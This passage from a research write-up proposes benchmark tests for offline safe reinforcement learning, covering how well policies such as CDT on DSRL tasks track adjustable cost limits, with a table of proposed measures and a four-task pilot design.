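Failure would be more informative than success, because if a policy cannot reduce an exactly recorded count of hazard steps when its limit falls, there is little reason to expect finer control over a vaguer preference. Researchers could test the link with human judgement by showing people pairs of drives at different settings, without revealing the settings, and asking which drive is more careful. People should usually choose the drive with the stricter setting, and the difference should become harder to see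 as the settings get closer.

### What researchers could build now

DSRL already has the recordings and simulators for most of the test with a single cost.

| Part of the test | Use in published work | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense grid of limits | Nine limits in GAS | Existing DSRL tasks and more test episodes |
| Return lost, wasted cost and smallest step | Proposed | References trained for each limit |
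| Monotonicity | Yang and Zhang, for returns | Existing DSRL tasks |
| Withheld middle bands | Filter available in DSRL; high returns withheld in other work | Existing DSRL data and a control for dataset size |
| Changes during an episode | Proposed | Simulator states that can be saved or replayed |
| Policy blind to the setting | Proposed | One additional policy per training run |
| Several adjustable costs | Ni and colleagues | New recordings with separate costs |
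| Severity of violations | Proposed for this test | New cost functions and recordings |
| Human judgement of the settings | Proposed | Videos of test drives and human judges |

A pilot could start with two tasks where CDT's cost followed its target fairly well (the swimmer's Velocity task and Point's harder Circle task) and two where it hardly did (the car's easier Goal task and Point's easier Button task). If the measures did not separate these two pairs, researchers would need to revise the measures before comparing new methods with them. The cheetah's Velocity task would be a useful fifth case, because CDT's nearly flat curve there may be the correct response, and a good benchmark should not penalise it.
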